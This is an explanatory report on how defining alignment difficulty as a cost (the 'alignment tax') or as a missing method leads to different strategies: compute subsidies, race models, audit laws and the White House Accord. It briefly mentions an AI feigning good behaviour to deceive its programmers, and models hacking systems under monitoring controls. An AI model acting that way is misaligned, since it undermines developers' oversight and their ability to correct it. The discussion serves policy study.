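# How the choice of alignment difficulty definition shapes AI strategy

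## Two meanings of "alignment is hard" and the strategies they suggest

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them want. Training can make a system very good at tasks without giving it the aims its developers intended. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, because people might get no chance to correct one that pursued the wrong aims.

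Researchers who say that alignment is hard often mean at least two different things. Some mean that a safe system costs more to build than an unsafe one, so developers who insist on safety fall behind. Others mean that nobody knows how to build a safe system, however much they spend. The 2023 debate over pausing AI often confused these claims, though they seem to call for quite different policies. Governments have familiar tools for getting companies to buy an expensive safety feature, but it is much less clear what they should do about a feature that nobody can design.

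### Alignment as a cost

"Alignment tax", or "safety tax", is the standard name for the extra burden of an aligned AI system compared with an otherwise equal unaligned one. Much of that burden is not financial. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

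If an unaligned system costs U and an equally capable aligned one costs A, then

tax = (A − U) / U

Suppose a developer can build a system for $2 billion if it ignores alignment, and an equally capable aligned system for $2.6 billion. The alignment tax is 0.6 / 2, or 30%. If a better technique cut the cost of the aligned system to $2.1 billion, the tax would fall to 5%. The cost definition of alignment difficulty (not a standard term) equates difficulty with the size of this tax.

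Most of the trouble in applying the formula comes from the words "equally capable", because alignment work can change what a model is able to do. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is ability that the model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback.
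- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, one fresh from its initial training on a large body of data, into one aligned enough to release.

Leike also proposed expressing lost performance in the same units as everything else, by counting the extra computing power the aligned model needs while running to match the baseline. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (Counting only the three additional answers, as the 100% figure does, would make it 30%.) He roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath. The time-to-deployment tax was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three, since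 the team could reuse its code and data.

Which of these matters most depends on what the developer is competing for. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws a parallel distinction between performance, cost and date, and gives a case in which a single percentage would mislead. Suppose the first AI project to reach some threshold improves so fast that it gains decisive power over all the others. A rival that arrives 100 days later would lose even if its system were twice as capable and half the price, which would make its tax look negative on performance and price.

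For current models, researchers can measure at least part of the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems (mathematics, coding, logic) after safety training:

tax on reasoning = max(0, score before − score after)

Their method for avoiding the drop adjusts each training step. At any step, one direction of change makes the model safer and another makes it reason better. Where the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. They report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and describe the tax as effectively eliminated. However, the mathematical guarantee is first-order, so it covers only the leading effect of each small step, and "safety" here means that the model recognises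 malicious requests and keeps harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answers. A zero tax on that property is weak evidence about how large the tax would be for a superintelligence that people could trust.

The tax can also be negative, although the formula in *SAVeR²* doesn't show this because it sets negative values to zero. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which is about building AI that follows the law, uses the term "alignment subsidy" for cases where alignment improves performance. InstructGPT is the usual example. According to Leike, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because models without such training are difficult to steer towards being useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that studies of the tax measure different aspects of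 the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. So even under the cost definition, calling alignment "hard" for existing models requires measuring the tax.

Christiano's 2019 talk also introduced the usual division of remedies, which AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?* summarises. One is to pay the tax by getting companies and governments to accept the extra cost and hold back a system until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until developers are willing to pay what remains. Political work mostly helps with paying the tax. A newsletter summary attached to Christiano's post on the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, describes part of strategy and policy work as improving our ability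 to pay technical taxes.

### Alignment as a missing method

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known source for the other meaning. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argues that alignment is lethally difficult. He would settle for a powerful system that could carry out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. He claims that we are not on course to get even such a system with current techniques.

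Nor does he think the problem is impossible. If a textbook from a hundred years in the future fell into our hands, he writes, with all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His illustration comes from the history of neural networks. For decades most researchers built them with sigmoid functions, which are fragile and pass training signals badly through many layers. The replacement, known as ReLU, is just max(x, 0), and it works much better. What we lack, on this view, is the alignment counterpart of that discovery. (One happy precedent does not show that alignment has a simple answer, of course. It shows only that a field can overlook one for a long time.)

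The method definition, again not a standard label, takes the difficulty of alignment to be how far we are from knowing any method that works. This distance is hard to measure, and Yudkowsky argues that ordinary trial and error might not close it. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethally dangerous things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it while it is weak enough to be safe, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to capability levels where they have never tested it. Some failures may not appear until then. For instance, a system cannot behave well in order to deceive its programmers until it is clever enough to think of doing so. Yudkowsky expects that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he worries that the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again.

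Alignment can be hard under one definition and easy under the other. In the textbook story, no one has a method today, but once someone finds it, an aligned system might take little more time or resources to build than an unaligned one. Yudkowsky also describes the reverse case. In *Aligning adds time*, he compares a responsible project, careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success, with one that cuts every corner, assuming that both have the same ideas and similar computing power. He expects the responsible project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He gives examples from engineering: teams have to test space probes far more heavily because no one can repair them after launch, and NASA has produced almost bug-free software at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Alignment, he says, could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice.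 Here he measures difficulty by the extra time and resources alignment takes, although he is the writer most closely associated with defining it as the lack of a method. The two views are consistent because his comparison of timetables assumes an aligned project that already has a fair chance of success.

### Four situations that look alike

"The alignment tax is high" can describe at least four situations.

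If the alignment tax is known and finite, someone can specify the aligned system and say roughly what resources it requires. Training present-day models to refuse dangerous requests is close to this case.

More often, people have good reason to think that an aligned system is achievable at a finite tax, but no one can reliably estimate the tax's size. Yudkowsky's "at least 50% longer" gives only a lower bound. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending, and lets it vary as the technology becomes more powerful. Some problems are "once-and-done", as when builders find a fire-resistant material and can go on using it cheaply. Others, such as computer security, need continual spending because each advance opens new lines of attack. He expects the typical curve to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. Each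 level of risk that people will tolerate has its own curve. When we have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, those curves lie far apart, so the same budget might buy near-certain safety or almost none.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats this uncertainty as a major reason why experts disagree. It starts from a five-step scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic, one step of which is a problem as hard as the Apollo programme. Apollo cost about $200 billion in current money, which the essay calls expensive but entirely affordable, so clear evidence that alignment was about that hard would be a strong case for much more research funding. But the comparison assumes that the basic science is already known, as the physics of getting to the Moon was in the 1960s. If alignment still lacks that science, Apollo's budget is a poor guide to what alignment would cost,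 because Apollo was mainly an engineering task.

A prohibitive tax is finite but too high for any developer or state to bear. People often use "prohibitive" more loosely. Leike says that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. That may be right for a single company, but if every company bore the same 10% tax, none would lose customers to another because of it. A 10% tax is finite and fairly small, even if it would ruin a firm that bore it alone.

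The total cost also depends on how widely developers apply the expensive treatment. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* observes that making the riskiest 0.1% of an AI system's actions 100 times as expensive adds roughly 10% to the total cost. This approach requires identifying the dangerous actions in advance, and the author concedes that risk might be too widely spread for that.

The tax is undefined when no one can specify an aligned system, because there is then nothing whose cost could be compared. In the formula, A has no value, so the fraction has no value either.

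An "undefined" alignment tax is different from an infinite one, though the literature can make the two easy to confuse. AISafety.info describes a range from "No Tax", where alignment requires no sacrifice, to "Max Tax", where an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite compute or be completely useless. If the aligned system is useless, no amount of extra compute makes it as capable as the unaligned one, so the tax is again infinite. Max Tax therefore means that no amount of time or compute would be enough to build an equally capable aligned system. Someone who believes this has reason to give up on aligned AI altogether.

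If no one knows how to build an aligned system, the alignment tax is undefined, and a developer's willingness to pay it makes no difference. Penicillin had no price in 1900 because it had not been discovered. No patient could have bought it then, however rich, yet it later became cheap. Yudkowsky uses an imagined textbook from the future to make a similar point about superintelligence. He thinks an aligned version is possible, and perhaps not even very laborious to build, but that no one today knows how to build it.

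A single technology can also move between these situations. Leike warns that the techniques that align present models will at some point stop working on more capable ones, particularly once those models do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate. The alignment tax could then be finite and falling for this year's chatbot but undefined for a superintelligence, so two people who disagree about the tax may have different systems in mind.

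### From definition to strategy

Each meaning seems to suggest its own strategy, and this inference needs to be tested against actual laws, draft treaties, research plans and company policies.

If the alignment tax is finite, developers can build a safe product but have an incentive not to. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a small model of this problem in which alignment has a cost c. When rewards for aligned behaviour are at least as large as c, selection favours full alignment. Without those rewards, the aligned share is at most p/c, where p is the chance of a shock in each cycle of training and deployment. With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 0.2 (a value invented here for illustration), the aligned share is at most 10%. The remedies are the ones governments use for other costs that competitors would like to avoid. Coordination gets rivals to bear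 the cost together, subsidies shift it to someone else, and regulation makes it mandatory.

If the tax is undefined, those remedies cannot work. A subsidy cannot pay for a system that no one can specify, and a law requiring one amounts to a ban. This seems to call for either an enforced, open-ended halt to advancing AI capabilities or a rule that research must find a method before development continues.

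| Situation | What people can say about A, the cost of the aligned system | Remedy that seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Known finite tax | They have a figure | Coordination, subsidy or regulation |
| Finite tax of unknown size | It exists, but estimates vary widely | The same, with a margin for error and money for better estimates |
| Prohibitive tax | It is beyond any company's or state's means | Reduce the cost, or do without the system |
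| Undefined tax | Nothing, since no one can specify the system | A halt, or research before further development |

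## Subsidies and compute prices in a model where safety can be bought

If a safe AI system costs more than an unsafe one, a government could subsidise developers, for instance by making compute cheaper. But a developer can use cheap compute to make its system safer or more capable, and competition pushes it towards capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models that choice mathematically, using Christiano's idea of a safety tax to study how the price of compute changes what rival developers spend on safety.

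### How developers split their compute

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It puts an amount X_p into performance and an amount X_s into safety, with these results:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

- p is the performance of the system, and B is how productive the developer is at creating performance.
- β is how well performance scales with compute. If β = 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double performance.
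- s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 4 mean four to one, or an 80% chance, because the probability is s / (1 + s).
- A is how productive compute is at creating safety, and α is how well safety scales with it. (The tax formula also uses the letter A, but there it means the cost of an aligned system.)
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster, unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

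Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. A low or negative θ might apply where customers insist on safety, as most people would with a self-driving car.

The developers then compete for a single prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by everyone's performance added together, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. Losers get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

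u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

where σ is the probability that there is no disaster. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so σ is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one. Two evenly matched developers with odds of 4 would get through safely 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If d is 0.5, each expects 0.64 × 0.5 − 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.14, before paying for compute. In the other version only the winner can cause a disaster, and the same two developers would be safe 80% of the time.

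The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so the authors used a computer to search for equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing its own spending. They checked each of their four claims at a finite number of parameter values and describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs.

### When cheaper compute makes disaster more likely

The first claim is that when identical developers all pay the same price, raising that price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β.

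The reason is easiest to see by substituting the performance equation into the safety equation:

s = (A / B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both its inputs by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Take α = β = 0.5, so that the threshold is θ = 1, and suppose that dearer compute leads a developer to halve everything it buys. If θ = 2, s rises by a factor of about 1.41, because the loss of performance does more for safety than the loss of safety spending does against it. If θ = 0.5, s falls to about 0.84 of its former value. Starting from odds of 4, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 80% to 85% in one case and fall to 77% in the other. (Real developers would probably also change how they split their compute when its price changed. The computer search allows for this, but the halving example doesn't.)

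This counts against the idea that a high alignment tax calls for subsidies. A compute subsidy for every developer is a price cut, so it makes disaster more likely when θ is above the threshold, which is when the safety tax is large. Someone who thinks of alignment difficulty purely as a cost could therefore have good reason to want more expensive compute and slower AI progress. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes the result as a reframing of the idea that slowing AI down may be good for safety.

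It is much harder to say which side of the threshold real systems are on. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, as a possible case where cheaper compute would help. The study is fairly weak evidence about the models of 2022 and even weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

### Choosing whom to subsidise

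A government could also subsidise compute for only one developer. The second claim is that a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as we want, if developers lose something in a disaster (d > 0). Once its rivals can barely compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

Smaller subsidies are riskier because, unless θ is low, safety at first gets worse as one developer's price falls, and it improves only when that developer's advantage becomes overwhelming. The claim also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If developers value better performance for its own sake, or want advanced AI sooner even without rivals, a dominant developer still has a reason to spend on performance. The authors accept that the claim is then not strictly true.

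Suppose that the government can afford only a modest subsidy, and that one developer gets more performance than its rival from the same compute (a higher B). Where either of them can cause a disaster, the better choice depends on θ:

- If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Helping the leader widens the gap and pushes the laggard to cut corners, so it is safer to help the laggard.
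- If θ is high enough, both are reluctant to invest in safety. Helping the laggard brings the two closer together and makes the race more intense, whereas a longer lead takes some pressure off the leader. It is then safer to help the leader.

Where only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the less productive one whenever θ is above −1. That range includes every case in which performance makes safety harder, and some in which it makes safety easier. But even the better subsidy can be worse than none. In the paper's example, where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidised developer pays half price, the safest policy at the highest values of θ is to subsidise nobody.

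The fourth claim concerns developers who disagree about A. A cautious developer thinks A is low, and so that safety takes a lot of compute, while a careless one thinks A is high. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the cautious developer is safer. This does not hold if each developer can cause a disaster independently.

When one developer is only slightly more cautious than the other, subsidising it can reduce overall safety. Its rival falls behind and cuts safety to catch up, and the cautious developer's extra spending on safety may not make up for that. If the government subsidises the less cautious developer instead, that developer feels less pressure to race, and the cautious one does not sacrifice as much safety to keep up. The problem can be worse if caution means expecting a disaster to be more costly (a higher d). In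 one example where d is twice as high for one developer, helping the less worried developer is safer at every value of θ shown. With A ten times higher and B half as high, helping the more worried developer becomes safer once θ is high enough.

These results are of limited use to a government, because it would need to know the gap between developers, where disasters come from and the value of θ before it could tell whether a modest subsidy helps. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because a developer could not get the discount if it spent all the compute on performance.

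*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds customers to the compute split, so extra compute for safety can come from either capability research or customers. In the starting scenario, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety. Taking compute from research delays the finished system, which also hurts customers if they could have used the compute freed when development ends. It is better to take the compute from customers if they would get more than about 63.5% of all compute once development is complete. Below that, research should contribute as well. Shifting compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario and isn't an estimate of the actual risk, so the direction of the change is more informative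 than its size.

### When no amount of compute buys safety

Jensen and colleagues do not discuss what happens if nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe. The next step is an inference made here from their equations. Suppose we fix the performance that a developer wants, p, and the odds of avoiding disaster that we would accept, s. Rearranging the safety equation gives the compute that the developer has to spend on safety:

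X_s = (s·p^θ / A)^(1/α)

If α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a tenfold fall in A raises the compute needed for safety a hundredfold.

For example, let β = 0.5, B = 1 and θ = 1, and consider a system with performance of 10 and odds of 9, which is a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Performance alone takes 100 units of compute. Dividing the safety compute by 100 gives the alignment tax, in compute:

| Productivity of safety spending, A | Compute needed for safety | Alignment tax |
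|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 81% |
| 1 | 8,100 | 8,100% |
| 0.1 | 810,000 | 810,000% |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No value |

Under the cost definition, the tax is finite whenever A is above zero, so it makes sense to ask who should pay it and whether someone could reduce it. At A = 0.1 the tax is probably prohibitive, but a large enough budget would in principle cover it. At A = 0, s is zero however much the developer spends, so neither a subsidy nor free compute would help.

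Strictly speaking, A = 0 describes an infinite tax, because no amount of compute is enough. It can also represent the method definition if A describes only the methods known today. Discovering an alignment method, like discovering penicillin, might then raise A from zero to 10 and make the tax finite. But developers in the model cannot spend compute on looking for such a method. They make a single choice about how to use their compute, and A stays fixed.

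The model assumes that safety can be bought. The paper supports its safety equation with studies in which some safety benchmarks improved predictably with compute, and it acknowledges that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. It is reasonable to assume that A is above zero for the systems in those studies, and the two definitions conflict mostly over systems that nobody has built.

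Developers in the model also cannot halt, since players cannot enter or fully leave the competition. According to the paper, the model is therefore likely to be a poor guide to situations where a developer might prefer not to produce anything. A = 0 is one of those situations, because disaster is then certain. A developer's payoff is −d − r(X_s + X_p), so every unit of compute it buys is wasted, and a developer who understood this would want to buy none.

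This suggests (again, this report's inference) that the method definition calls for an *enforced* halt only if some developers don't accept it. If everyone knew that A was zero, nobody would have a reason to race for the prize. The danger comes from developers who think A is higher than it is. They would take a subsidy, spend part of it on safety work that doesn't help, and use the rest to build a more powerful system. Developers might also carry on because weaker systems earn money along the way, which a model with one prize at the end leaves out.

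Other models let firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) up to a maximum. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond a safety threshold. This threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so they can't buy faster progress on safety, but it will catch up if both pause for long enough. That makes a temporary pause look attractive, but it assumes that safety research will keep succeeding.

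*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a result close to the A = 0 step. In it, a regulator promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline on how long development can be delayed. To guarantee both, the regulator needs a lower bound on how productive safety research is, because the guarantee has to hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. It seems to follow that a regulator who cannot rule out zero productivity has to give up one of the promises, and an open-ended halt gives up the deadline.

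### Why firms pay for safety without a subsidy

The developers in these models care about safety because a disaster would hurt them. Firms may have commercial reasons to invest in preventing more ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose its reputation or have to pay a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

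An agency's cost for each unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents that training could prevent. Here β is how quickly training reduces accidents. If β = 0.5, a hundred times as much data cuts the preventable cost to a tenth.

This model therefore also assumes that safety can be bought. More data always helps, and it never makes the AI less useful, because Tsoy assumes that firms have already found the cheapest balance between safety and usefulness. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors that fall predictably with more training. The assumption seems fair for such errors.

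The provider's data helps every agency, but it suits each agency's work less well than the agency's own data would. Suppose that 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of an agency's own, and that their value grows as the square root of their number. An agency that wants the equivalent of 150 examples would collect 50 itself. If the provider doubled its contribution to 20,000 examples, they would be worth about 141, and the agency would collect only 9. The total stays at 150, so extra effort by the provider may just replace effort by the agencies until the provider's data alone is worth more than the total each agency wanted.

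Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its work benefits all the agencies but it captures only part of that benefit when it bargains with them over fees. The agencies might collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate separately.

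Tsoy finds that regulators can increase total investment by setting a minimum level of safety, fining firms for accidents or subsidising safety data. A subsidy to the agencies works if they already collect data, but if they rely entirely on the provider, it needs to go to the provider. These subsidies avoid the main problem with cheap compute because they pay for safety training rather than an input that firms could also use to race ahead. The two may be harder to tell apart in practice, and the paper assumes perfect enforcement of minimum safety rules.

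If the rules are too strict, agencies may also stop using the language model, or the provider may shut down its service. Tsoy counts these exits as a drawback of regulation, which makes sense when the worst outcome is bad travel advice, but someone worried about superintelligence might count them as a success.

### Why waiting can seem pointless in a race

Developers can also buy safety with time. Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. After a period τ of safety research, the chance that the system is aligned is

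π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is how quickly safety research pays off. If λ is 0.1 per month, a year of research gives a 70% chance of alignment and two years give 91%. Tan assumes that λ is greater than zero, so safety is purchasable by assumption here as well, and the price is delay.

Normally, an investor facing a risky and irreversible decision has good reason to wait and avoid an expensive mistake. Tan argues that this reason disappears in a race where the winner takes everything and everyone suffers from a failure. The state that deploys first pays an investment cost I and gets a prize V if its system is aligned. If the system is misaligned, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are

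leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The same expected loss from disaster appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, but the leader expects a net gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because states there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

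Suppose that I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5. A state would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 120, or above 220 if both states' losses are counted. If the disaster were twice as bad, the threshold for preferring to lead would stay at 20, while the threshold for a positive expected value would rise from 120 to 220. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without deterring either state from deploying.

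This result depends largely on how the model defines waiting. A state that waits gets the follower's payoff, in which its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so it loses the prize and gains no safety. If both states waited, π would rise and both might be better off, but neither can rely on the other to wait. Tan acknowledges that the results were more hopeful in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it.

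A state can become more willing to race if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose one state puts its own chance of alignment at 50% and its rival's at 40%. With the same figures as before, the smallest prize for which it prefers to lead falls from 20 to zero, because deploying first now seems to protect the world from a more careless rival. For similar reasons, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

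Tan does not consider the case where λ is zero, but it gives much the same result as setting A to zero in the compute model. The chance of alignment stays at zero however long the states wait. A leader would get −D − I and a follower −D, so neither would want to deploy if both understood the situation. In the model that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies to the White House Accord, going slowly without learning about safety only prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

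Tan proposes two main ways to make states wait. The first is to share the prize, and in the example, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of it would raise the value at which states deploy from 20 to 220, the best level for both states combined. The second is to make the leader put up collateral before deployment and lose it if it deploys without independent safety certification. To have the same effect, the collateral would have to equal 2D, or 200 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still help, especially against survivable disasters.

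Monitoring might help too, by reassuring each state that its rival is not about to deploy. But it could also set off a sprint near the end, if the trailing state sees that it is about to lose. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

The collateral scheme also needs someone who can certify that a system is safe. Certification is plausible if alignment is expensive but people know how to do it. If no one knows how to build an aligned AGI, no honest certifier could approve one, and a large enough deposit would amount to a ban.

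## Audit laws and the White House Accord: imposing the cost on every developer

A government can require every developer to pay for safety instead of subsidising it. A company that bears a 10% alignment tax alone may lose its customers to cheaper rivals, but a common rule removes that disadvantage by making the rivals pay too.

Without a rule, companies deciding separately end up with less safety than they would choose together, which economists would call a market failure. A second failure is that a catastrophe would hurt people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and a company has little commercial reason to consider their losses. A common rule deals with the first failure by applying to every company. It deals with the second only if it demands enough safety, because a whole industry can comply with a standard that is too weak.

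### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), Illinois went further by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", which Hoodline's news report *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) describes as firms whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), these developers must publish and annually update a framework covering how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models, govern themselves and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also publish a transparency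 report before deploying a new or substantially changed model.

According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They must also send the state their audit reports and publish redacted versions.

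The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, enforced by the state's attorney general. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. If skipping some safety work saved more than that, the company might still find it worthwhile, unless it feared bad publicity or repeated penalties.

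None of these duties requires a developer to show that its model is aligned. The developer writes the framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with it. If a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that fails a certain test, a competent auditor should catch a release that breaks the promise. But a developer with no idea how to align a superintelligence could still pass the audit, as long as it had described the risks and followed its own procedures.

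A common rule also has to reach all the relevant competitors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway. That seems right for the largest companies, but a well-funded start-up with little revenue would escape the audits even if its models were just as dangerous. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, so the three laws may not last. In July 2026, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not yet enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

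### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It is voluntary, and it covers only the companies that signed. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

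1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
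4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the text acknowledges that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

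The companies have since agreed, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have the board committee meet by then. These deadlines cover setting up the process, and there is still no stated penalty for missing one.

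The Accord comes closer than the Illinois law to a requirement about the AI itself. A promise to ensure that models don't hack into systems concerns what the models do, whatever procedures the company follows. But the outside auditor only assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and could confirm that without showing that the models won't hack into systems.

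The promise to fix problems could be the most demanding part of the Accord. If a company's monitoring showed that a model was misaligned and nobody knew how to correct it, the company could keep its promise only by withdrawing the model or abandoning its training. Read strictly, the Accord might therefore require the company to stop work on that model, but it contains no explicit requirement to stop and gives nobody the power to enforce one.

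### How much of the race a rule could remove

The Accord also has no provisions on how fast companies develop AI. Gan argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that it therefore will not slow the race. In Gan's model, three developers go through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its compute for safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose their final payoff.

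When the developers race, they spend 50% of their compute on capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, as in the starting scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan takes this probability and the takeoff length from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The next step in the model is to work out whether a developer would accept one more month of delay. If all three developers slow down by a month, the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff, falls by an amount V. (A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75.) Waiting a month for their profits costs the developers 0.25%, so if they decided together, they would accept the delay whenever V was above 0.25%.

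A developer deciding alone gets less from slowing down, because its own research causes only a third of the hazard. It also loses more. Besides the 0.25%, it gives up about 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. It slows down only if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%, or V > 8.25%

For any number of developers, N, the condition is

V > N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how much a head start helps in winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075 per month, so a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

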